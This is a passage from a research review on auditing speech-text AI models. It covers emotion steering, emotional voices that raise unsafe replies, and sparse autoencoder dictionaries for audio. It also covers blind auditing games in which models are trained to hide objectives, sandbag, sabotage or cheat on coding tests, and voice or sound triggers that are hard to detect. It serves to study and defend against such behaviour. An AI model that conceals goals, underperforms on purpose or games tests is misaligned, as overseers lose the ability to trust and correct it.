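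They also made the edit with a sparse autoencoder, changing only the 33 to 102 features that contributed most to the contrast, out of at least 24,576. This raised the share to at least 99 per cent in 17 of the 18 combinations, including DeSTA2.5 on questions, where adding the full difference had left the share at zero at every strength. It is odd that only one of the edits worked in that case, because both follow the difference between the same two groups of recordings.

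These figures count only recordings of the tone that the edit favours, so they don't show that the model has become better at judging tone. A model that answered "angry" every time would also score 100 per cent. In the example above, adding 3 to all four scores would correct the answers for both questions and leave the answers for both statements right. Adding 6 would turn every answer into "question", but the model would still get 100 per cent of the questions right. If the scores for the two tones overlapped, no constant could make every answer correct.

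The edits also work where there was supposedly little to recover. On VESUS, where the lens found only a weak signal in Qwen2.5-Omni, the share of angry recordings that the model labelled angry rose from 17 to 100 per cent. In Phi-4, which is supposed not to perceive emotion in CREMA-D, it rose from 45 to 100 per cent. Peng and Nuchged acknowledge that strong edits also change answers for the opposite tone, and describe the effect as a bias towards one answer.

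Removing a signal is a better test of whether the model uses it. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that switching off the neurons linked to one emotion mainly harms recognition of that emotion in three models, including Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3. These models evidently use emotion to some extent when a user asks them to name it.

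### How attributes develop across layers

Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *AudioLens*, tracked four attributes through the layers of DeSTA2, Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio: the speaker's gender, language and emotion, and the animal making a sound. They applied the logit lens at the end of prompts such as "The speaker's emotion is" and recorded how often the correct label had the highest probability among the options. This share generally rose with depth for recordings that the models identified correctly, but for the others it peaked at some layer and then fell sharply. The researchers conclude that later layers can degrade information that earlier ones hold.

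Part of that contrast follows from sorting the recordings by whether the model answered correctly. At the last layer, the share must be 100 per cent for correct answers and zero for wrong ones, so the two curves have to separate. The peak in the wrong-answer curve before it falls is more informative, but with only five emotions to choose from, a layer that carried no information would still favour the right one about a fifth of the time.

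Yang and colleagues also estimated where each attribute becomes readable by averaging the layer numbers, giving more weight to layers where the correct label ranked first more often. Emotion became readable last in all three models, at layers 29 to 31, and gender first, at layers 24 to 26. Accuracy was 34 to 64 per cent on emotion and 89 to 92 per cent on language. The models may recognise emotion poorly because few layers are left to process it, or emotion may become readable late because it is hard to recognise.

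Unlike the edits above, their attempted repair depended on what the model had heard, because they took each recording's own activation from an informative layer and added it back five layers later. They also measured accuracy across all the options, which applying the same change to every recording cannot raise very far. DeSTA2's accuracy on animal sounds improved by 16.3 per cent in relative terms, which is only a few percentage points because the model had averaged 18.7 per cent on that task. The gain also depended on choosing the right strength for the added activation.

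Information about some tones of voice seems to fade as it passes through a model's layers. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (Li, Dong and Vesal, 2026) used recordings of 51 people reading neutral sentences aloud during an experiment with painfully cold water. Seven models did no better than chance at telling from the voice whether the speaker was in pain. When the speakers stated their pain rating aloud, the same models scored between 89 and 99.7 per cent. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a probe detected pain with 74.1 per cent accuracy at the first encoder block, but its accuracy declined in deeper layers.

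Pitch behaved differently in the same model, Qwen2.5-Omni. Its last layers still held enough information to account for about half of the variation in average pitch, yet it picked the higher-pitched of two exaggerated recordings only 60 per cent of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the right recording every time but could not recognise pain. An auditor therefore can't assume that the same diagnosis applies to every vocal cue, even within a single model.

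### Speaker emotion and unsafe answers

A speaker's emotion should sometimes change the answer, as when angry speakers in VoxSafeBench ask about dangerous tools. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that no speech-text model responded suitably more than 20 per cent of the time, while text models given a written note about the anger did so 88.8 per cent of the time. The failure is not inevitable, since *ParaBridge* (2026) gives examples of a modified model adapting to vocal cues that the original largely ignores.

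A speaker's emotion sometimes makes a model more willing to answer a plainly harmful request, though it should not. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 520 harmful written requests converted to synthetic speech. Each request had one neutral version and 15 emotional ones, covering five emotions at three intensities, for a total of 8,320 recordings. The speaker's voice stayed the same, and at least three listeners had to agree on the emotion and its intensity. An AI judge labelled the models' replies.

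| Model | Neutral voice | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2 | 0.1, angry | 0.4, sad |
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.5 | 1.2, angry | 2.8, sad |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.1 | 2.8, angry | 4.8, disgusted |
| MiniCPM-o | 3.3 | 3.1, sad | 8.0, angry |
| SpeechGPT | 17.5 | 12.8, angry | 17.5, neutral |
| SALMONN 7B | 34.2 | 21.7, fearful | 34.2, neutral |

*Unsafe replies in per cent, for six of the ten models.*

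No single emotion produced the least safe replies in every model, and two models were least safe with a neutral voice. For the safest models, the differences amount to very few replies. Qwen2.5-Omni's rates for angry and sad voices correspond to 2 and 6 unsafe replies out of 1,560. The clearest effect is in MiniCPM-o, where the rate of unsafe replies to angry speech rose from 3.5 per cent at low intensity to 16.9 per cent at high.

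Feng, Liu and colleagues conclude that medium emotional intensity often poses the greatest risk. They compared intensities for each model's most dangerous emotion, and medium was the worst level in only five of the ten models. In DeSTA2.5, medium intensity led to just one more unsafe reply out of 520 than low intensity did.

Some of the variation may come from how accurately the model interprets the speech. When the speaker sounded angry, the share of SALMONN 7B's replies that were unsafe fell from 34.2 to 22.3 per cent, but the share without a standard refusal phrase rose from 82.7 to 91.3 per cent. So more of its replies were neither unsafe nor recognisable refusals, as would be expected if the model had misinterpreted the request.

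### An experiment that would connect emotion to refusal

No experiment has yet shown conclusively how emotion in a voice changes refusal inside a speech-text model. The closest is an exploratory analysis of Qwen2-Audio by Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, which found that emotional speech was associated with weaker refusal-related activation. They present this finding as a source of hypotheses. They also describe the model as having 784 attention heads, but it has 1,024, so someone should repeat the analysis before relying on it.

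*EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied text models with a method that could be adapted to speech. It added emotional statements to written requests and measured the change along a refusal direction, in the first-token refusal margin and in the full reply. Harmless requests moved towards refusal on all three measures in two models. In Llama 3.1, refusals of harmless requests rose from 17.2 to 21.4 per cent. Reversing the shift in a set of refusal-related features lowered the rate to 18.8 per cent, but reversing a random direction lowered it to 19.5 per cent, so the causal evidence is weak.

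A version for speech could work as follows:

1. Actors record harmful and harmless requests in neutral and emotional voices, using the same words each time. The researchers ask the model to repeat each request and set aside any that it misheard.
2. They find an emotion direction from separate recordings of everyday sentences, and harmfulness and refusal directions from neutral requests. They then measure all three directions, the refusal margin and the full reply for each new recording.
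3. While the model processes an angry recording, they replace only the part of the activation along the emotion direction with its value from the neutral recording of the same request. Random directions, with changes of the same size, serve as a control.
4. In a separate run, they leave the emotion alone and hold the part along the refusal direction at its neutral value.

If the third step restored the neutral reply, the model's representation of emotion would be causing the change in refusal. If the fourth step also restored it, the effect would probably pass through the refusal direction. A drop along the harmfulness direction would suggest that the model represents the request as less harmful when the voice is angry. The researchers would have to report harmful and harmless requests separately, because an edit that made the model refuse everything would look like a success on the harmful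 ones.

Foo and Lee, and Peng and Nuchged, both studied Qwen2.5-Omni in detail, but its unsafe replies barely vary with the speaker's emotion, so there is almost no effect to explain. MiniCPM-o's response to angry voices would be a better place to start, if it also occurs with human recordings.

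## Feature dictionaries for voices, accents and sounds

The experiments on refusal, conflicting inputs and tone all began with a property that researchers already suspected. A sparse autoencoder instead lets them start from a list of features, often called a dictionary, and then work out what each one responds to. This appeals to auditors because the list might include a feature nobody thought to test for, such as one for a particular regional accent in a model that screens job applicants.

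### Training a dictionary on sound

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for two models that turn sound into vectors. These were the encoder of a small version of Whisper and HuBERT, which learned from unlabelled speech by filling in hidden stretches of recordings. They trained a separate dictionary for each of the 12 layers in each model, using activations from about 2,800 hours of audio, at 50 activations per second. Roughly 40 per cent of the audio was speech, 45 per cent was music and 15 per cent was other sounds.

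Each dictionary expanded an activation from 768 numbers to 6,144 feature values. It kept only the largest values in each batch, an average of 50 per activation, so a busy moment could use more features than a quiet one. Training rewarded only an accurate copy of the activations, so it did not guarantee that the features would make sense to people or that a second run would find the same ones.

To test stability, the researchers retrained HuBERT's dictionaries from different random starting weights. They counted two features as a match if both were active in more than half of the moments when at least one was. For example, if one feature is active at 100 moments, another at 80, and both at 70, then at least one is active at 110 moments. The overlap is 70 / 110, or 0.64, so the features match.

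| Recordings used to compare the runs | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 7 | 29 | 48 | 70 | 51 |
| Everyday sounds | 7 | 23 | 37 | 44 | 30 |
| Music | 6 | 25 | 41 | 55 | 37 |

*Percentage of HuBERT features with a match in the second run.*

Over half of the features were consistent across runs in only three of these fifteen comparisons, although Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues say that over half are consistent. Some features may lack a match only because they were never active in the recordings used. For Whisper, the researchers compared each dictionary with a half-trained version of itself, which is little evidence of what features a fresh run would produce. Fewer than 3 per cent of HuBERT's features had a match in Whisper, so an auditor cannot reuse a list of feature names from one encoder on another.

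### Naming a feature from its clips

The simplest way to name a feature is to listen to the clips that activate it most. EllenaR (2023), in *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, did this with 10,000 two-second clips and the smallest Whisper model, in what was probably the first such study of a speech-to-text model. Many neurons seemed to stand for a single speech sound, such as "m" or "ch", and so did features from a sparse autoencoder. But when EllenaR also listened to clips that activated certain neurons less strongly, those neurons responded to several sounds, so listening only to the strongest clips can make a feature seem more specific than it is.

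Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, automated the naming for Qwen2-Audio. They trained dictionaries on three layers of its text backbone, using about 118,000 clips of sounds and emotional speech. To choose clips that represent a feature, they scored each one:

score = average activation × share of tokens where the feature is active

Suppose a clip has ten tokens. A feature that is at 10 for one token and zero for the rest has an average of 1 and is active 10 per cent of the time, so the clip scores 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. If the feature is instead at 1 for eight tokens and zero for the rest, the clip scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The score therefore favours sustained sounds. A feature that responds strongly to a brief click and weakly to a steady hum could be named after the hum, which is a drawback for an auditor looking for short hidden triggers.

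The researchers then kept the 5,000 features whose top four clips were most alike. An audio model wrote a caption for each clip, and a text model named each feature by summarising what its captions had in common. Experts listened to the top clips for 50 randomly chosen features and rated the names 4.29 out of 5 on average. Names that the same procedure produced for raw neurons averaged 2.13.

Sparse features are clearly easier to name than neurons. But the experts judged each name against the clips that activated the feature most strongly, so their ratings cannot be used to detect the problem that EllenaR found at lower activations. The captions are also a weakness. A similar procedure used by Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues labeled a feature for the sound "ba" as "a man is speaking", because the captioning model was trained mainly on music and sound effects.

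In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test on CosyVoice3, a text-to-speech system built around a small Qwen language model. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro named each feature from its five strongest examples. It then rated how well the name fitted each of a new set of examples, which mixed weaker examples of the same feature with examples of other features.

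At layer 20, feature names had an AUROC of 0.921 for features that respond to text, 0.653 for those that respond to speech, and 0.558, barely above chance, for those that respond to both. Some names did very well, including one for the sound "k", but a typical name for a speech feature is a rough guess. The same Gemini model wrote and judged the names, so these scores may be too high.

### Steering with a named feature

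If a feature represents laughter, increasing it should produce more laughter. Koriagin and colleagues tested this in CosyVoice3 by changing one feature at a time while the model generated speech, using 40 voices and ten texts. They then evaluated the recordings with separate classifiers.

| Feature's name | What the researchers measured | No steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laughter-like sounds | Probability of laughter | 0.015 | 0.791 |
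| Speaker's gender | Probability that the voice is male | 0.629 | 0.944 or 0.063 |
| Speech rate | Seconds of voiced sound | 3.96 | 10.57 or 2.75 |

*The last two features were steered in both directions.*

These changes are large, match the feature names, and appear in the voice itself. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) similarly selects six features to steer each emotion in a synthetic voice.

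Faisal and colleagues steered Qwen2-Audio's descriptions of voices by fixing one feature at a chosen value, then counted how often the model's answer changed to the target. The answer changed to "happy" 68 per cent of the time for sad recordings, to "angry" 47 per cent of the time for happy recordings, and to "male" 61 per cent of the time for female speakers. Steering raw neurons changed at most 13 per cent of answers. As with Peng and Nuchged's edits to tone, this measure doesn't show whether steering improved the model's judgement or only pushed it towards one answer.

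### Recognising a sound and erasing it

Removing features is a harder test of whether a feature captures a whole concept. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues report that erasing a concept takes only 19 to 27 per cent of the features. Those figures come from one experiment, in which five speakers read out letters of the alphabet. The researchers removed HuBERT's features one at a time, starting with those that best distinguished the letter "A", and retrained a classifier after each removal. After they had removed 1,152 features, or 19 per cent, the classifier could hardly recognise "A", but it still recognised the other vowels well until more than 27 per cent were gone.

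The gap between the two figures suggests that some features are specific to "A", but the count depends heavily on the classifier. With a standard setting that discourages large weights, removing only 160 to 400 features was enough. The researchers prefer the higher count because a classifier with this setting may miss information that is still there, but they acknowledge that the classifier without it was unstable with so few recordings.

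By contrast, one or two features were enough to recognise a vowel. Accent was harder to erase and required removing about 2,000 of the 6,144 features. If an auditor switches off one good accent feature, plenty of information about accent will therefore probably remain. The tests also don't show whether HuBERT uses any of that information.

### Accent and gender in codecs and speech recognisers

Accent may already be hard to isolate before sound reaches a text backbone. In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined four codecs, which turn sound into discrete tokens. They averaged each codec's vectors over each recording, converted the average into sparse features, and trained a classifier on those features to separate North American from British speakers. They call a codec more interpretable if this classifier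 does nearly as well as one trained on the original average. This definition of interpretability is narrow, since a classifier can succeed with features that nobody can name.

The researchers also tested separately how much the classifier relied on which features were active and on how strongly they were active. In EnCodec, a codec built to reproduce sound accurately, giving the classifier only the list of active features lowered its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, by 19 to 45 points. The same change lowered the score by only 7 to 10 points in Mimi and SpeechTokenizer, whose training also drew on models of speech. Scores for those two codecs fell more, by 19 to 39 points, when the classifier was given the strengths without the features they belonged to. An auditor who records only which features are active could miss most of the accent information in EnCodec.

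In a follow-up study, Wang, Feng and colleagues (September 2026) steered age, gender and accent in five codecs. They took the 30 features most typical of each group, strengthened those of the target group, and reversed those of the original group wherever they were active. They then converted the result back into audio and ran a classifier on it.

Steering worked best on gender. It moved female voices towards male in all five codecs, though the opposite shift was weak in two of them. It was better at making older speakers sound younger than at making young speakers sound older, and it shifted a South Asian accent towards North American more easily than the reverse. In Mimi, steering 30 random features had smaller effects, so the selection does find features relevant to these traits. But steering also generally made the words harder to recognise and lowered the sound quality, so the features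 evidently encode more than the trait they were chosen for.

Simpler methods already show that speech recognisers represent gender and accent. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reports results from probes trained on the encoder of Whisper's large version, which Qwen2-Audio also uses. One probe identified the speaker's gender with 94.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 87.8 per cent from asking Qwen2-Audio directly. Another distinguished four accents with 97.0 per cent accuracy.

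A probe is a more direct way than a dictionary to test whether, for example, an encoder represents accent, provided the auditor has labelled recordings from enough speakers. In Koriagin and colleagues' work on CosyVoice3, the Welsh and New Zealand groups contained one speaker each, so those accent probes may have learned to recognise the individual speaker rather than the accent.

### Speech that nobody said

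Whisper sometimes writes fluent text when given only noise or music. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues tried to reduce this by steering. They trained a classifier to predict, from the sparse features, which non-speech recordings Whisper would treat as speech. They then shifted the 100 most influential features in the opposite direction. Averaged over three collections of sounds, false detections of speech fell from 37 to 11 per cent of recordings. The word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1 to 5.5 per cent. Tripling the steering strength almost eliminated false detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4 per cent.

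Some of the improvement did not come from steering. On one collection, replacing Whisper's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them lowered the rate from 51 to 36 per cent. The researchers have no explanation for this. The study also relied on Whisper's estimate of whether speech was present and did not count invented words.

A follow-up, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026), shows how a dictionary's training data can limit its use.

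| Version of Whisper | Non-speech treated as speech | Word errors, clear English | Character errors, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 72.6 → 14.1 | 3.5 → 4.5 | 27.0 → 93.0 |
| Large | 86.9 → 27.3 | 2.1 → 3.7 | 10.5 → 66.2 |

*Percentages before and after steering with sparse features.*

An auditor who tested only English would see a modest drop in performance and miss the near-total failure on Chinese. Even without steering, inserting the large model's dictionary roughly doubled the model's errors on Chinese, averaged over layers. Aparin, Popov and colleagues think this probably happened because the dictionary was not trained on Chinese speech, so its copy of Whisper's internal activations loses information the model needs for Chinese.

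Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues studied invented text using probes instead of a feature dictionary. A probe on several layers of Whisper's decoder, the part that writes the transcript, separated speech from non-speech perfectly, even though Whisper had transcribed the non-speech as coherent words. Another probe separated Whisper's accurate transcripts from its worst ones with 93.4 per cent accuracy on one collection and 88.1 per cent on another. On the same collections, probes on Qwen2-Audio reached only 70.2 and 83.6 per cent, so this way of detecting bad transcripts may work much less well on a speech-text model.

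Researchers used activation patching to trace a related fault, in which Whisper repeats a phrase over and over. In tests on 102 recordings that tended to cause the fault, replacing the output of one decoder component that reads from the encoder stopped 76 per cent of the repetitions. A single attention head in another layer had a similar effect. This gives an auditor a specific part to monitor, which a list of sound features would not.

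The encoder can also favour a likely word over the one spoken. In 700 synthetic sentences with an unexpected word, such as "white lice" where the context suggests "white rice", Whisper wrote the expected word 153 times. Disrupting parts of the encoder with activations from white noise made it write the spoken word in 130 of those cases. The researchers tried many components, so some corrections may be due to chance. Still, the result suggests that expectations about meaning affect the encoder as well as the decoder.

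### Accurate copies with unclear features

Developers often judge a dictionary by how well it reconstructs activations. *Faithful Is Not Interpretable* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good reconstruction indicates meaningful features in seven audio encoders. Alongside sparse autoencoders, the researchers trained transcoders, which use sparse features of one layer to predict the activation at the next. The transcoders accounted for up to 99.8 per cent of the variation in the next layer, but in a small Whisper model the researchers found no routes between layers specific to a single class of sound.

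Across all the transitions they measured, the correlation between accuracy and this kind of specificity was only 0.123, so accuracy accounts for about 1.5 per cent of the variation in specificity. A copy's near-perfect accuracy is therefore almost no evidence that its features have clear meanings.

The encoders also differed greatly in how many features held the evidence for a label. In CLAP-HTSAT, which learned to match sounds with written descriptions, about eight features on average held most of it, while the speech encoders spread it over larger sets of features with mixed meanings. When the researchers corrupted the recordings, Whisper's overall activation kept roughly the same direction, but the features that a classifier relied on stopped firing. An auditor who identified features in quiet studio recordings might therefore not find them active in a noisy phone call.

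### What a missing feature means

Dictionaries are most relevant to whether a model registers traits such as gender, accent and emotion, and to why it invents speech. None of these studies looked for features of harmfulness or refusal in spoken requests.

An auditor who found a gender feature in Qwen2-Audio could switch it off and repeat He and colleagues' question about whether a speaker deserved a promotion. If the answers changed, and switching off random features had no such effect, this would be evidence that gender influences the decision. If the answers stayed the same, the model might still be using gender through other features, much as accent information remained in HuBERT until a third of the features were removed.

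Finding no suspicious feature is even weaker evidence, because a dictionary can be incomplete even when it reconstructs activations well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data in which they knew every true feature. The autoencoders accounted for 71 per cent of the variation but recovered only 9 per cent of the features. Recovery may be better or worse on real activations, but nobody has a full list of their true features to check against.

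The auditor may also have examined the wrong layer, as can happen with a probe. *Listening at the Right Layer* reports that using only an audio encoder's last layer lowered scores by at least 10 points in about half of the combinations of encoder and task. Or the concept may have no single matching feature. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues found individual features for laughter and sneezing but no reliable ones for breathing or animal sounds, and suggest that the encoders spread these sounds over many features.

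Even if a dictionary contains the dangerous feature, its caption may sound harmless. If a certain pronunciation of "ba" switched off a model's safeguards, the auditor might see only the caption "a man is speaking" and move on. Better captions would help, and more layers and training runs would fill some of the gaps in the dictionary. But because a sparse autoencoder learns from activations, it has little chance of learning a feature for a trigger that appears in none of the training recordings.

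## Blind tests of audits on models with planted behaviours

An audit that finds nothing is reassuring only if its method reliably finds hidden behaviours. Researchers can measure this only on models whose hidden behaviours they already know, so they plant behaviours for the audit to find. In a blind test, a red team trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and a blue team investigates it without knowing what the behaviour is. The published tests described here all used text models.

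### The hidden-objectives game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) set the pattern for these tests. Its target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, had dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips. They all served a single objective, which was to get high scores from the reward model, a program that rates replies during training. The red team, which prepared the model, also trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four blue teams, which audited the model, found the objective. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that direct questions never revealed it under realistic conditions, but methods based on sparse autoencoders could.

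AI agents can replay the game, unlike people who already know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its features won 13 per cent of the time. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so both rates may be lower on a new model.

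Feature analysis and searching the training data were both key to winning. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the internal tools worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviours back to the training data that caused them. Without that data, agents won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with internal tools such as sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders therefore seem to have been useful in this game mainly for suggesting what to search for. This seriously limits outside auditors, who can often download a speech-text model's weights but not its training data.

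Agents without the data did better with a newer tool, the natural-language autoencoder, but still succeeded in only 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. The tool resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it turns each activation into a written description instead of a list of feature values. One copy of the model writes the description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from it.

The descriptions can also be wrong. In one example from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the model was completing a rhyme about a carrot, but the description quoted a nonexistent line about a white jacket. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims. They also found that long training made the tool worse at some auditing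 tasks, although every score had improved at first.

### Thirteen sets of tools on 56 models

AuditBench has 14 hidden behaviours, compared with one in the hidden-objectives game. They include flattering users, opposing AI regulation and subtly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B by training on either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either examples of evasive replies alone or the examples plus a penalty for confessing. They used every combination of behaviour, planting method and training against confession, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

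The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses activations | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 35.5 |
| Raw text for the model to continue, many samples | no | 58.0 |
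| User messages written by the model, many samples | no | 53.2 |
| Replies with a forced opening, many samples | no | 51.6 |
| Results from Petri, an automated tester | no | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | yes | 22.3 |

*Average over all 56 models, for six of the 13 set-ups.*

Five of the tools used the model's internals: sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Their average effect depended on the target model's training. With the milder training against confession, they raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents, but changed it by less than a percentage point on models that had learned from conversations. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

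Across all 56 models, these gains and losses almost cancel out. Honesty steering accounts for much of the loss. The other four internal tools together were roughly 3 points ahead of chat alone, while the best output-only tools were 16 to 22 points ahead.

That comparison makes the output-only tools look better than they are, for two reasons. Another AI model wrote many varied prompts for the three best tools, and without those prompts they did no better than chat. Continuing raw text also works especially well on models trained on documents, where it found the behaviour more than 80 per cent of the time. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

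### Evidence that the auditor did not use

Sparse autoencoders sometimes helped a great deal. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and an agent that could only chat with it discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent saw features related to regulation, asked the model about AI policy and succeeded in 8 of 16 runs.

Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder again provided a relevant clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

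Agents also failed to make good use of evidence from outputs. Petri's summaries described one model growing increasingly enthusiastic during conversations, which was the planted behaviour, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. Agents could also have the model continue raw text, but when they had to write the passages themselves, they never tried it in two thirds of runs. Honesty steering harmed the audits by making models report faults they did not have, which sent agents after false leads.

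Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Some of the gap reflects the limits of Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable auditor might have recognised the programming clue. A tool that does poorly on AuditBench may therefore still reveal something. But an audit depends on both the auditor and the tool, so a test has to measure them together.

### Clean models among the suspects

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the agent is not penalised for making nine wrong guesses. In real audits, some models are safe, and a false accusation could delay a release or waste weeks of work. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes both clean models and sandbaggers, models that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities.

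The red team prepared two sandbaggers and three clean models. It could also add distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying probes for deception. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three clean models. It then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models, which raised its score to two out of five, the same score it would have got by accusing every model.

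The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks, which made them more useful than reading transcripts. But they also reacted to distracting behaviours in clean models, a problem that would have been missed if the test had not included such models. The blue team found it hard to know when to trust the probes.

An output-only audit at Anthropic went much better than the sandbagging game. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two clean ones. A researcher who reviews real models before release had access to about 2,100 automated test conversations and correctly identified all five models within two hours. The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing, which probably explains most of the difference.

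On its own, the automated agent flagged only one of the three sabotaging models. Individual conversations with the other two contained clear sabotage, which the agent usually noticed, but it lost this evidence when it averaged its scores and summarised its findings. The researcher recovered the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

### Planted and natural behaviours

Results from blind tests apply to real audits only if planted behaviours are about as hard to find as those that arise in ordinary training. Planted behaviours may well be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small, readable part of a model's activations.

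Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, studied 61 small models. They planted three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, with seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that each behaviour appeared about equally often whatever the method. How well four internal tools detected a behaviour still depended heavily on the training method. The most realistic method, which works the behaviour into the developer's own training data, often made the behaviour harder to detect.

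But planting can also make a behaviour harder to read from a model's internals, because crude training damages the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 models from the same collection. The logit lens revealed more about the planted behaviour in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. This correlation pools three behaviours, so differences between them may explain part of it.

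*Pando* (2026), a benchmark of models with planted decision rules, argues that internal tools that struggle in this simple setting are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. The argument is appealing, but it holds only if the planted rules are easier to find than behaviours in a real audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace found that the released models scored only 85.7 per cent as well as the original on chat quality, and that their written reasoning had become much less natural. This damage weakens the argument because it may have caused some of the tools' failures.

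Behaviours that nobody planted provide a different kind of check. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected thousands of them from two main target models and others. In one example, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". AI agents had to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders did not improve their predictions.

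The result of this experiment suggests that the tools are poor at identifying causes. Their output often included both the edited detail and the behaviour, but almost never linked them as cause and effect. The result does not show that the tools are useless for finding something hidden, because the agents already knew the behaviour and a possible cause.

Auditors still need planted behaviours because they are the only ones with a known answer. Auditors can plant the same behaviour by several methods and distrust a tool that succeeds with only one method.

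### A blind test for speech

No one appears to have published a blind test of this kind on a speech-text model. *STEP* (2026) comes close by detecting planted audio triggers from a speech model's outputs alone. But it looks for one known type of attack, while the blue team in a blind test does not know what kind of behaviour to expect.

Speech gives a red team more ways to hide a planted behaviour than text does. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) showed in *You Are the Trigger* that one person's ordinary voice can set off a planted behaviour, and *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes background noises that do the same. Narrow triggers are hard to find even in text models. Lamerton and Roger's audits, which examined only the model's outputs, found nothing unless the auditors knew whom the planted behaviour favoured.

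A speech version could work as follows:

1. The red team takes an open model such as Qwen2.5-Omni and plants harmless habits, such as recommending a certain brand of tea. In some copies a spoken word triggers the habit, in others a volunteer's voice, and in others a background sound such as rain. The team rotates the habits among the triggers and uses at least two training methods. It also checks that every copy still understands speech as well as the original.
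2. It trains clean copies on the same voices and sounds but with normal replies, so that auditors cannot pick out the planted models just because they react to rain. Some clean copies get a visible quirk, as in the sandbagging game.
3. A referee divides the auditors at random into two groups with equal time and the same recordings. Both groups can talk to the models and make new recordings, but only one can examine activations.
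4. For each model, the auditors estimate the chance that it is clean and name any habit and trigger they suspect. The referee counts misses and false accusations separately for each type of trigger, and keeps a log of what every tool displayed. The log would show whether a failure came from the tool or from the auditor.

If the recordings include the volunteer's voice, auditors can set off the habit and only have to notice it. Without that voice, the test would show whether internal tools can find a trigger when auditors don't have the sound that sets it off. There is some reason to think they can. The sparse autoencoder that exposed the model's scepticism about regulation used activations from 50 general prompts, although the model expressed that view only when discussing specific legislation. However, that model was in AuditBench's easiest group.

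Five models would be too few for such a test to compare three triggers. The results for voices and background sounds would matter most, because auditors can already test suspicious words by typing them. If access to activations helped auditors only with spoken words, it would add little in the cases where a speech audit differs from a text audit.

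## The evidence needed before relying on a speech audit

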